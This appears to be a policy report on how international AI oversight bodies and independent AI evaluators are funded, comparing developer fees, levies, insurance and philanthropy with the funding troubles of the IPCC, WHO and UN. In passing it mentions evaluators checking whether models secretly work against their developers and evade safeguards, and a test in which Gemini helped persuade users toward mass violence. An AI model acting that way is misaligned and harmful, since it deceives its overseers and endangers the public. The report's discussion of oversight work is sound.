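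Staying out can also lead other countries to look for another partner. AEI cites a World Economic Forum count in which 118 countries belonged to no significant international AI governance initiative, while seven, all from the developed world, belonged to all of them. A club of like-minded states offers little to most of the 118, while WAICO at least offers them a vote and perhaps some training. aicentral's *China Plants The Flag* reports that a June 2026 academic study compared WAICO with 15 other AI governance bodies and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones made development its central concern.

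American policy can't be the main cause of WAICO, because China proposed it before the Assembly created the UN Panel. But each American withdrawal makes it easier for China to present itself as the power that supports cooperation. After the Pax Silica declaration, the Chinese foreign ministry criticized, in VOA's words, "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI.

### Rival bodies and shared standards

Competition between bodies does little harm when they produce assessments. A second scientific review costs some money, but its authors may catch an error in the first. The same is true of many tests. If American and Chinese institutes separately test the same model and both find that it can help to disable a power grid, other governments will have more reason to believe the finding.

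The value of a technical standard depends on how many people use it. Suppose 100 developers each pay $200,000 to document their tests in one agreed format, for a total of $20 million. If two groups of countries require incompatible formats, developers that sell in both must pay twice, raising the total to as much as $40 million. The extra spending improves safety only if the second set of tests finds something the first missed. Governments outside both groups must also decide which format to accept, and a small country may have to accept the one its largest supplier uses.

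It is too early to tell whether WAICO will divide standards in this way. Interfax reports that its official functions include making technical standards more consistent and helping AI systems work together. WAICO could do this by writing separate standards for its members, or the members could agree on a common position before they vote at ISO. The second approach might change the content of a standard, but there would still be a single international one. According to the Belarusian account in a second Interfax report, WAICO will also support the UN's work on AI governance, so its members have at least not declared it a replacement.

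The US and China are trying to share some safety work without a common institution. Ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi planned for November in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would discuss how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced AI. This suits those who want governments to keep control, because neither side has to fund or obey a body that the other might influence.

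It helps other countries only if the two governments choose to share what they learn. It may also be fragile. In September, Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents, but two months later it was still not operating, and the two governments relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

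## Whether AI developers should pay for their own oversight

Besides governments and foundations, developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, could pay for oversight. They have far more money than the bodies that assess or test those models. In September 2026 the heads of two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. A month later, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that nobody had settled how to fund these evaluators. "The problem, as always, is money," said Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University.

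### Two views of company money

A developer collects the revenue from its model, while part of any harm would fall on people who never used it. If taxpayers also pay for the testing, they subsidize the business that exposes them to the risk. Supporters of charging developers want the price of AI to include the cost of oversight, so that the companies and their customers bear it. A charge that rose with a model's dangers would also give developers a reason to reduce them.

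Anthropic and OpenAI could afford to pay for their own oversight. Press reports based on unnamed sources put Anthropic's run rate (current sales projected over a full year) above $65 billion at the end of July 2026 and OpenAI's near $70 billion in late September. These figures are uncertain, but together they come to about $135 billion. An international body that cost $50 million a year would take about 0.04 percent of that, or a little over three hours of sales.

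Evaluators also compete with developers for staff. METR is a non-profit that tests whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an appeal for donations that fundraising limits whom METR can recruit, "especially given the skyrocketing comp" that AI companies offer. If developers drive up the salaries that overseers have to offer, it seems fair to ask developers to help pay them.

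The opposite view is that an overseer must not be indebted to developers. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) proposes an international body that would look for signs of AI systems acting outside human control. It would rely mostly on public information, such as transcripts of AI conversations that users post. Based partly on 14 interviews with experts, the paper calls sustained funding from outside the industry the most effective structural step available.

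A developer could weaken its overseer without bribery by hiring the evaluator whose methods it liked best, or by leaving open whether there would be another contract next year. Evaluators also have a lot of room for judgment, because researchers still can't reliably predict from tests how an AI system will behave in the real world, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An AI evaluator who picks an easy test may break no clear rule, unlike an accountant who hides a debt, so independence matters more for the evaluator.

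People on both sides could accept some kinds of company money. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it receives support from UK AISI and has a contract with the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law. Taxes fund both of these government bodies, and technology companies pay some of those taxes. Few people would say this makes METR dependent on the companies, because no developer can withhold its taxes when it dislikes a report.

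### Five ways to pay

The effect of company money therefore depends on who sets the amount, who chooses the overseer and who can stop paying. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sets the amount | Who chooses the overseer | Who can stop the money | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | The company | The company | The company | Anthropic's $5M grants for research on users' wellbeing |
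| Pooled research fund | Each donor sets its own share | The fund's managers | Any donor, for its own share | Philanthropic pools that support METR |
| Fee to a chosen auditor | The company and the auditor | The company | The company, when the contract ends | Anthropic's payments to Accenture |
| Compulsory levy | Lawmakers or a public authority | Lawmakers or a public authority | Lawmakers | The EU's supervisory fee on large platforms |
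| In-kind support | The company | The company | The company | Free use of models for METR |

Gifts leave all three decisions to the company, but they can still fund work that benefits everyone. Anthropic set up a $5 million programme to pay for independent research into how AI affects users' wellbeing. Grantees also get access to Anthropic's models and technical support. They build evaluations and publish them as open-source projects that any developer can use. Anthropic promises not to interfere with the work, but it chose the subject, and a researcher who wanted to examine its security instead would have to find another donor.

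A pooled fund deals with part of this problem. Suppose four developers each give $5 million a year to a fund whose managers choose the projects. If one developer leaves in anger over a report, the fund loses a quarter of its income but carries on. However, all four might dislike research that supports stricter regulation, and the managers would know it. Managers from outside the industry and pledges lasting several years would give better protection.

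Bollinger and colleagues warn that a company's gift through a foundation or a donor-advised fund (an account from which a donor recommends grants) recreates the same dependence "at one remove". They would treat it as cautiously as a direct payment. International bodies that accept company donations, as the UN Panel may, would need a similar rule. Otherwise, a company could avoid their disclosure requirements by giving through an intermediary.

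### Evaluators inside the companies

The largest recent experiment in company-funded oversight began on 12 September 2026, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, matched a pledge by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Each promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company with roughly the access of an employee.

Anthropic is trying two ways of funding its oversight. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that its first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and that Anthropic will fund the work directly. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. In October it gave six METR researchers employee-level access, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Since METR refuses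 company money, its donors are presumably funding the six researchers' work.

The Accenture contract shows why an evaluator's fee may be a smaller problem than its other business with the developer. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million for an evaluation and $100 million from other work with the same developer. If a harsh report carried even a 6 percent risk of losing the other work, the expected loss would be $6 million, more than the whole fee.

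In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that it offers to pay all outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and that some decline. It argues that independent testing needs stable funding. No payment depends on the result of an assessment, which rules out the crudest kind of influence, but this promise doesn't cover whether OpenAI will hire the same assessor again.

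OpenAI also published extracts from its contracts with assessors. Assessors had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their research, and the contract terms were confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect secrets and check facts. That is reasonable, but it could also use its right of approval to block embarrassing findings. The same clause would bind even assessors who took no money.

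Control over publication became the main dispute in the autumn. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). Three days later, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in its talks with some evaluators.

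Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. It reserves the right to approve reports from new firms while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators can disclose whether the company made major redactions. Both companies worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. The worry is legitimate, but the details a company most wants to protect may be the ones that reveal how dangerous a model is.

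On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

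In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Apollo's six people will stay for four months, and Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks. They can't read the staff's internal messages, and none of the four evaluators is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR proposed a broader survey than the one it got.

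Some of the terms are better than the 2025 extracts. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't demand a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts weaken its conclusions. If OpenAI won't confirm something that Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can say so. These rules protect readers whether or not OpenAI pays for the work.

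Goodfire's findings are mainly for researchers at OpenAI, its client, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. According to thezvi, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator whose client might buy it has more at stake than a fee.

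OpenAI says its four agreements also support its commitments under the White House accord of 29 September. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary accord, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". In effect, each company picks its own auditor. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the White House later gave the companies until 31 December to set up evaluation partnerships and until 31 January 2027 to create independent committees to review compliance. Nobody knows what happens to a company that misses either deadline.

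Developers could pay the fee into a common account, and an independent office could assign evaluators and pay them from it. This would keep the fee but remove most of the company's discretion. A developer could object to an evaluator with a commercial conflict, such as one that also worked for a rival, but couldn't replace it for being strict. Companies would have to give up the choice of evaluator, which the accord leaves to them.

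### Free models and the problem of access

Testing an advanced model takes a lot of computing, and developers usually charge by the *token*, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. METR has strict rules on money from companies, but it accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies it assesses and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. It therefore still depends on companies for part of what it needs.

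Donated tokens cost developers little but can be expensive for an evaluator to replace. Suppose an evaluator with a $20 million budget uses donated tokens that have a list price of $5 million a year and cost the developer $1 million to provide. If the developer withdrew them, it would save $1 million, but the evaluator would have to find $5 million, a quarter of its budget, or do less testing. A developer could therefore gain a lot of influence over the evaluator for little money.

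Bollinger and colleagues regard contributions in kind as unavoidable. They would let a monitoring body accept model access, computing power and loaned staff from a developer, but only under a written agreement that gives the developer no say over what the body studies or publishes. They worry most about computing power, arguing that a body that runs its own operations on a developer's machines can't assess that developer independently.

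A safety body that paid list price for access to models would no longer be accepting a gift, but it would still depend on the developer. A developer can refuse to let a paying customer examine a model before its release, and UK AISI's large budget didn't help when the US government intervened. Secure access needs a law, or at least a contract that the developer can't easily end.

Evaluators also need a developer's employees to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs will tell an evaluator less, even if a foundation fully funds the evaluator.

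### The FrontierMath dispute

The best-known dispute over company funding of AI testing concerned FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 and kept the problems unpublished so that models couldn't learn the answers in advance. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, but Epoch AI didn't disclose this until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2 percent.

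Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was paying for them. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and its promise not to train on them was only verbal. A developer had therefore paid for a test of its own models and could see most of the answers, which its competitors could not.

Epoch AI's leaders admitted that they should have been more open. They said their contract had prevented them from disclosing the arrangement earlier and that they should have negotiated harder. In their defence, they pointed to a set of problems that OpenAI hadn't seen, which would let them check its results. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said he believed OpenAI's score was genuine but couldn't vouch for it until the organization had finished its own evaluation.

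The public version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, lower than the score OpenAI had announced. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the two tests used different versions of the problem set. But outsiders would have found the gap easier to interpret if Epoch AI, which set the test, hadn't had a contract with OpenAI.

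OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath can reasonably be defended. Hard original problems are expensive to produce, and without a sponsor the benchmark might have been smaller or never existed. Other companies and researchers used the results for years to compare models. The damage came mainly from secrecy and from giving the sponsor the answers. A better contract could have prevented both by letting the organization name its sponsor from the first day and leaving the problems with a third party.

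Philanthropists have since given the organization much larger sums. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker, gave it $70,000 for FrontierMath in March 2025, $8.5 million the next month and $22.7 million in October 2026. The page covers donations of $70,000 or more. OpenAI's money paid for commissioned work, which a list of donations may omit, so evaluators should publish both kinds of funding.

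### Audits that the law requires

Curl's proposal for an international AI body shows how a compulsory fee might work. Member states would pass laws requiring leading developers to undergo an audit by the body. He estimates that about 45 companies have the resources to build their own foundation models (large general-purpose models) and prices an audit at $200,000. The audits would raise $9 million a year, which he rounds up to $10 million.

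The sum is close to the IPCC's budget, but some of it would have to pay for the audits. If each audit cost the body $150,000, it would have $2.25 million left for other work. To raise $50 million from the same 45 companies, it would have to charge each about $1.1 million. Listed American companies already spend an average of $2.2 million a year to comply with the financial reporting rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

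A flat fee would burden the smallest developers most. A $1.1 million fee would be trivial for OpenAI, but it would take more than 5 percent of the revenue of a start-up with $20 million in sales. Curl warns that rules for the most capable models could protect established companies by making it harder for new ones to enter the market. Basing the fee on sales or computing power would largely avoid this problem.

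### How Europe charges large platforms

The European Union already makes technology companies pay for their own supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year the Commission estimates the cost of this supervision and divides it among the companies, roughly in proportion to their number of users. The law caps each company's fee at 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income in the previous year.

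The companies can't choose a different supervisor or stop paying because they dislike an investigation. They can sue, as Meta and TikTok did over their first fees. On 10 September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's fee decisions for both, because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in decisions sent to individual companies rather than in a *delegated act*, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block.

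The court left the fee itself intact and kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly. Supervision therefore didn't lose its funding during the dispute. An AI levy would attract similar lawsuits, so the law creating it should include the formula and provide for payments to continue during any challenge.

The cap would be a bad model for AI because it depends on profit. A platform that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta complained that this left profitable companies to cover a disproportionate part of the bill. AI developers spend huge sums on research and data centres and may report losses for years. They would need combined profits of $100 billion to owe $50 million under a cap of 0.05 percent of profit. The same rate applied to the $135 billion of reported sales would raise up to $67.5 million.

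### How oil importers pay for spills

An international body can't tax companies unless governments give it that power, as they have for oil pollution. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds collect money from companies that receive oil by sea and use it to compensate victims of tanker spills when the shipowner and its insurer don't cover all the damage.

Every year, each member government reports which companies in its territory received more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea, and how much each received. The governments then decide together how much money the organization needs. Its secretariat divides that total by the tonnes reported and invoices the companies directly. If the total were £10 million and the reported oil came to a billion tonnes, companies would owe one penny per tonne, and a refinery that received two million tonnes would owe £20,000. Governments don't have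 to cover what a company fails to pay unless they have agreed to.

This system charges companies where the oil arrives, so it doesn't depend on the countries that produce it. The United States has never joined the current fund, which has more than 100 member states. An AI treaty could similarly charge developers for what they sell in member countries, wherever they build their models. If those countries accounted for 20 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales, a $50 million levy would be a little under 0.2 percent of that revenue. The US government would probably object to a foreign charge on American companies, but it couldn't stop the treaty from taking effect.

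The comparison with the oil funds has weak points. Their secretariat can't invoice companies that a government hasn't reported, and some governments file late or not at all. Tonnes of oil are also easier to verify than AI sales, which a company could book through a subsidiary in a country outside the treaty. The oil funds mostly pay for damage that has already happened, so victims and their governments push for the money, but few people will lobby for a tax to prevent an accident they can't picture.

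A levy doesn't guarantee independence, either. Lawmakers set the rate, and developers can lobby them to keep it low. If the body's income rises with AI sales, it could also be reluctant to slow a release. Setting the budget first and then dividing it among the companies, as the EU and the oil funds do, removes that incentive.

### Insurance as a kind of levy

Governments could also require developers to insure themselves against catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) favours a narrow requirement that would encourage the few leading developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own. Each member would help pay for the others' disasters, so it would want the mutual to inspect the other members properly. Premiums would fund the inspections, and some of the mutual's safety research could benefit companies elsewhere.

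Insurers have sometimes done such work well, enforcing safety codes, auditing how companies manage risk and even lobbying for stricter laws. But critics of the idea point out that insurers have also underpriced policies to win customers and encouraged superficial compliance. A single mutual would have no rivals to undercut, but the companies it inspects would own it. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which didn't fund the research but could benefit from a requirement to buy insurance.

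The mutual would have little reason to publish its findings, because it would serve its members rather than the public. Governments would need to require publication if they wanted those findings to be a public good.

### Philanthropy instead

Bollinger and colleagues want foundations to be the main funders of their monitoring body, which they expect to need about $50 million over its first two to three years, or $17 million to $25 million a year. Foundations concerned with long-term risks have already supported similar organizations, can plan beyond the next election and don't have to favour their own country's companies. Bollinger and colleagues name METR and Apollo Research among the closest models for the body.

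METR has shown that an evaluator can operate without developers' money. Its supporters include foundations, individual donors, pooled philanthropic funds and UK AISI. In her earlier appeal, Barnes said METR would accept donations from individual employees of AI companies if they weren't senior decision-makers and together provided less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction, and it discloses conflicts of interest that it can't remove.

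Philanthropy has its own biases, which Bollinger and colleagues discuss at length. Foundations are not accountable to voters, either directly or through elected officials. Those that fund AI safety tend to share assumptions about which dangers matter and how soon they will come, and these assumptions could influence what a monitor looks for. Most of the money comes from the United States and some from the United Kingdom, so a monitor might pay less attention to how AI systems fail in Nigeria or Indonesia. Donors elsewhere may have close ties to governments with their own AI ambitions.

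The paper therefore recommends limits on the share any one donor or region may provide, and someone able to enforce them. It also recommends adding government money through international channels. Such limits are sensible but hard for a new organization to meet. Epoch AI's largest recent gift would pay for roughly one year of the monitoring body's work, but few foundations can give that much. If no donor could provide more than a fifth of a $20 million budget, the body would need at least five donors able to give $4 million a year each.

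Foundations may not be able to pay for everything either. Suppose an embedded researcher costs $500,000 a year, including overheads. A team of six at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would cost $18 million a year, which donors could probably afford. But Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, commenting on METR's work at Anthropic, said six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. With 30 people at each company, the cost would be $90 million a year.

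Philanthropists are already covering some costs that regulators would normally bear. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, describes grants to non-profits that help the European AI Office because it lacks the capacity to enforce the rules by itself. FAR.AI, a research group, received $500,000 to develop tests of whether models manipulate people. An earlier FAR.AI test found that Google's Gemini would help persuade users to support mass violence if asked indirectly. After the group disclosed this, Google built its own tests, and Gemini's compliance on those topics fell by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge.

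That is a large return on a small sum, though the account comes from an organization with an interest in showing that its grants work. Donors are also paying to make a law enforceable against some of the richest companies in the world. A levy on those companies could replace the donations once the law was in place, with the AI Office choosing the testers.

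## Which kinds of funding last when a large funder leaves

Any funder can leave, whether a developer, a foundation or a government. Supporters of assessed dues expect these compulsory payments to be more reliable than gifts when that happens, while supporters of voluntary funding expect another funder to step in. The international AI bodies are too new for anyone to know who is right, but since 2025 several older organizations have lost American money or are still waiting for it. Among them, the IPCC is funded by gifts, the UN's regular budget by dues, and the WHO by both.

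### A fund that lives on gifts

The IPCC's authors are volunteers, so most of its trust fund pays for representatives of developing countries and former communist economies to attend meetings. No government is required to contribute. The IPCC (2026) reported that donors gave CHF 3.8 million in 2025, while it spent CHF 6.9 million. (A Swiss franc is worth somewhat more than a dollar.) Its cash fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million in a year.

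The loss of American money probably explains the latest drop in the IPCC's income. The IPCC (2025), which lists every donor's gifts since 1989, recorded CHF 5.3 million for 2024, including CHF 1.4 million from the United States. The total for 2025 was about CHF 1.5 million lower, and the United States had given nothing by the end of June. If it also gave nothing in the second half, the other donors together gave almost exactly as much as in 2024 and did not replace the American money.

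The European Union's recorded gifts also fell, from CHF 3.1 million in 2023 to CHF 40,000 in 2024, a bigger loss than the American one. Some of that drop may be bookkeeping, because the IPCC often records a multi-year pledge in the year the donor makes it. But in 2024, when the United States was still paying, the fund was already spending more than it received.

Other donors made up for a loss of American money once before, in 2017. The United States had given CHF 2 million in 2016, or 45 percent of the total, and gave nothing in 2017, yet the total rose slightly to CHF 4.6 million. Norway increased its gift from CHF 58,000 to CHF 455,000 and Sweden from CHF 80,000 to CHF 393,000, and Britain, Switzerland and the Netherlands also gave much more. The 2017 total includes about CHF 0.8 million that donors promised that year but paid later. Without that money, the other donors still replaced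 roughly 70 percent of what the United States had given.

The next year France promised CHF 4.7 million in four equal payments from 2019 to 2022, which gave the IPCC nearly CHF 1.2 million a year that it could plan around. When the pledge ended, France went back to giving about half as much a year. The United States had also resumed contributing in 2018, at a fifth of its old level, so the other donors never had to support the fund without it for long.

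### How long the IPCC's money would last

The IPCC secretariat's fundraising paper combines three levels of spending with three levels of giving for 2026 to 2029, when the IPCC has to finish its seventh set of reports. Under planned spending, governments and authors meet in person and the full reports appear in five more languages. Significant cuts would move most meetings online from 2027 and limit translation to the summaries and glossaries. Severe cuts would move every meeting online and end translation, scientific editing and printing.

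| Spending, 2026–2029 | Total cost (CHF) | Gifts needed per year to match spending | Gifts needed per year to finish the reports and keep CHF 5M | Cash at the end of 2029 if gifts stay at CHF 3.8M a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 32.9M | 8.2M | 5.8M | None (empty by the end of 2028) |
| Significant cuts | 26.2M | 6.6M | 4.1M | 3.7M |
| Severe cuts | 17.4M | 4.4M | 1.9M | 12.5M |

Gifts would have to rise by 116 percent from their 2025 level to match planned spending. In the fourth column, the IPCC spends all its savings except CHF 5 million, which it keeps to pay for an orderly closure. Gifts would then need to rise by only 52 percent, but the IPCC would start its next set of reports with almost no savings.

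With severe cuts, the IPCC could operate on its 2025 income and rebuild its reserves after 2026. But the cuts would come largely from travel and translation, so they would mostly hurt countries that can't pay for their own delegates or work easily in English. From 2026, the IPCC's fund also pays CHF 300,000 a year for administrative support that the World Meteorological Organization used to provide in kind.

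Later figures are no better. By June 2026 the IPCC had received 19 percent of its approved budget for the year, according to the Pacific news service PINA. The low share partly reflects timing, since less than a third of the 2025 gifts had arrived by the end of June 2025. In the spring, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, told Inside Climate News, in *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*, that he had no "existential angst" about the money. But in October he put contributions at CHF 3.5 million a year and said they needed to rise beyond CHF 5.8 million unless spending fell sharply, according to Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning*.

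By then the IPCC also had a problem that more money couldn't solve. Governments must approve its budget, by consensus where possible, and at a meeting in Addis Ababa in October they failed to do so. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) called the result a "serious funding crisis". The underlying dispute was over whether the next reports should all appear before a UN review of climate action in 2028. India, Iraq, Syria, Burkina Faso and Tunisia opposed discussing the budget until governments had settled the work plan. None of the five appears on the IPCC's list of donors from 1989 to June 2025, so a government can hold up such a fund's spending without having paid into it.

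Governments agreed on the 2027 budget on 4 December, in a resumed online session. They deferred the argument about timing to a March 2027 meeting in Singapore, as Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) reports. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the IPCC's group on climate science, called the IPCC's announcement "misleading" because work could continue only "under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Governments still have to contribute the money that an approved budget allows the secretariat to spend.

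### Raising dues before the largest donor left

The WHO was already trying to reduce its dependence on gifts when the United States announced its departure. Dues made up only 16 percent of its budget for 2020 and 2021, according to the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay. In 2022, members agreed to raise dues to half of the core budget by 2030–31 at the latest. They raised them by 20 percent for 2024–25. In May 2025, after the American announcement, they approved another 20 percent increase, which should bring in $90 million a year.

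If a 20 percent rise in dues brings in $90 million a year, the remaining members must have owed about $450 million a year before it. The United States' 22 percent share would have been about another $127 million, so the rise replaced perhaps 70 percent of the lost American dues. It was far too small to replace the American gifts as well, and the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. The extra dues over those two years come to $180 million, about a sixth of the cut.

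To set dues without the United States, the WHO prepared calculations under a "78% model", in which each remaining member would keep its usual percentage and the American 22 percent would go uncollected. Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity instead divide the American share among themselves. The WHO's model is easier for a finance minister to accept than a bill that rises because another country left, but it builds the shortfall into the budget.

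The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told its board in February 2026 that without the higher dues "we would have been in a far worse situation than we are", UN News (2026) reported. He has an interest in thanking the governments that fund the WHO, but the two increases are large enough to support his claim. They bring in about $165 million a year from the remaining members, or roughly 8 percent of the new budget.

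He also said that the WHO had raised about 85 percent of its core budget. In May 2025, eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal* had put the budget gap at $1.7 billion, or 40 percent. If both figures refer to the same $4.2 billion, the WHO raised about $1 billion in nine months. Some of that may have come from donors who would have given anyway, so it can't all be counted as money given to fill the gap.

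The cuts were still severe. By December 2025 the WHO had lost 9.4 percent of its staff, and it expected to lose nearly a quarter by mid-2026. At the members' meeting in May 2026, delegates warned that the losses were weakening its response to health emergencies, according to Health Policy Watch.

Replacement money can also come with conditions that stop it from covering what the lost money paid for. For example, a new grant for one disease doesn't pay an accountant whose salary used to come from members' dues. In *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025*, the WHO (2025) reported that it had, or expected, 96 percent of the money for its main programmes. But members were paying their dues more slowly, so it relied more on gifts with narrow conditions and couldn't cover some existing jobs.

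### Dues that members don't pay

Every member has a legal duty to pay into the UN's regular budget, which makes it the safest of the three on paper. But in January 2026, António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" by July (Massoud, 2026). He wrote that the crisis differed from earlier ones because of "decisions not to honour assessed contributions". He didn't name anyone, but a UN official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the United States owed nearly $2.2 billion.

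The United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026) reports that by the end of April, members had paid $1.67 billion of the $3.3 billion due for the year. They still owed $2.8 billion, including debts from earlier years. The United States owed $2.04 billion of that, or nearly three years of its dues, while China owed $429 million and Japan $152 million. Some of these sums were probably just late, since governments pay at different times of the year.

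Until the money arrives, late payment can do as much damage as refusal to pay. The UN expected to collect 91 percent of the year's dues by December, but it had only enough cash to meet its legal obligations until the middle of August. The old rule on unspent money would also have required it to credit members with about $1.3 billion in 2027 for the regular budget and peacekeeping. The trial rule of June 2026 should prevent much of that credit.

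No other member took over the American share, and under the scale of assessments, none has a reason to. Some members paid sooner, which can delay a cash shortage but doesn't increase the year's total. By the end of April, 106 members had paid in full, five more than a year earlier, and 11 had paid before the UN sent out its bills.

The UN cut spending instead. The Assembly approved a 2026 budget 7 percent smaller than the 2025 budget, according to The Statesman's *UN faces “imminent financial collapse” as dues pile up*. The UN also began cutting peacekeeping spending by 15 percent because of announced reductions in payments. At the end of April, members owed $3.5 billion for peacekeeping, more than they owed the regular budget.

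A government that stops paying dues still owes them. If the United States later pays half of what it owes, the UN will get about $1 billion. The IPCC has no such claim on a donor that stops giving. Over ten or twenty years, this is an advantage of dues, but the UN may never collect the debt and can't use it to pay this month's salaries.

### A private donor that stepped in

The clearest recent rescue is that of the secretariat of the UN climate convention, the UNFCCC, which collects dues for its core work and gifts for extra projects. Abnett reported in *Countries agree 10% increase for UN climate budget* that its members raised the core budget by 10 percent for 2026–27, with China paying more. But by the end of June 2026, the secretariat had only 67 percent of the €40.8 million it needed for the year.

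The UNFCCC (2026) used €6.9 million from an unnamed non-government donor to pay for activities that dues were supposed to cover. It cited unpaid dues and the income it expected to lose through "the withdrawal of a Party", presumably the United States. The gift brought its funding to about 84 percent of the year's core costs.

Private donors have also become very important to the UNFCCC secretariat's other work. In the first eight months of 2026, Bloomberg Philanthropies gave $12 million of the $37 million in gifts listed in the UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026), nearly twice as much as Germany, the largest government donor. Foundations together gave just over half of the total. They can provide money faster than a treaty body can change its dues. But the secretariat now has a new large funder that could leave, because nothing obliges Bloomberg Philanthropies to pay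 next year.

### The size of the loss and the size of the savings

Dues covered a larger share of these organizations' needs than gifts did. The UN expected to collect 91 percent of its dues in 2026, while gifts to the IPCC covered 55 percent of its spending in 2025. The comparison is rough, because the UN figure is a forecast and seems to assume that the United States pays something. If the United States paid nothing and everyone else paid in full, the UN would collect 78 percent. Arise News reports that Guterres gave a figure of 77 percent in his January letter.

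The remaining payers behaved much the same under both systems. Most UN members went on paying their dues, and the IPCC's other donors seem to have kept their gifts at about the 2024 level. Few payers joined the United States in withdrawing support or gave more to replace its money. Each organization's loss therefore depended mainly on the share of its income that had come from one payer. The UN's scale caps that share at 22 percent. The IPCC has no cap, which is why it could lose 45 percent of its income in 2017, although other donors stepped in that time.

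One plausible reason donors rescued the IPCC in 2017 but not in 2025 is that they now have many more requests to meet. A European government that wants to make up for American withdrawals has to choose between the IPCC, the WHO, the climate secretariat and dozens of others, while also paying its UN dues. If so, the 2017 rescue is a poor guide to what happens when a large funder leaves many bodies at once.

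In the short run, savings mattered more than the type of income. The IPCC had the weaker income, but at the start of 2026 it had enough cash for about two years of spending at the 2025 rate. At the end of April, the UN had enough for three and a half months. The IPCC could keep working while it argued about its budget for most of a year, whereas the UN had to hold back spending straight away.

Suppose an organization costs $10 million a year to run and loses a donor that pays $4 million of that. If the other donors keep paying, $20 million in savings would cover the gap for five years. Without savings, the organization must cut 40 percent of its work at once or find new money within months. A right to collect dues would help only if the departing member respected it.

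### What an AI body could replace

The UN Panel is supported by gifts and borrowed UN staff, so it could suffer if a donor left or if members didn't pay the UN. The United States has never appeared among the Panel's donors, but its unpaid dues could still leave the Panel with fewer UN staff to help it.

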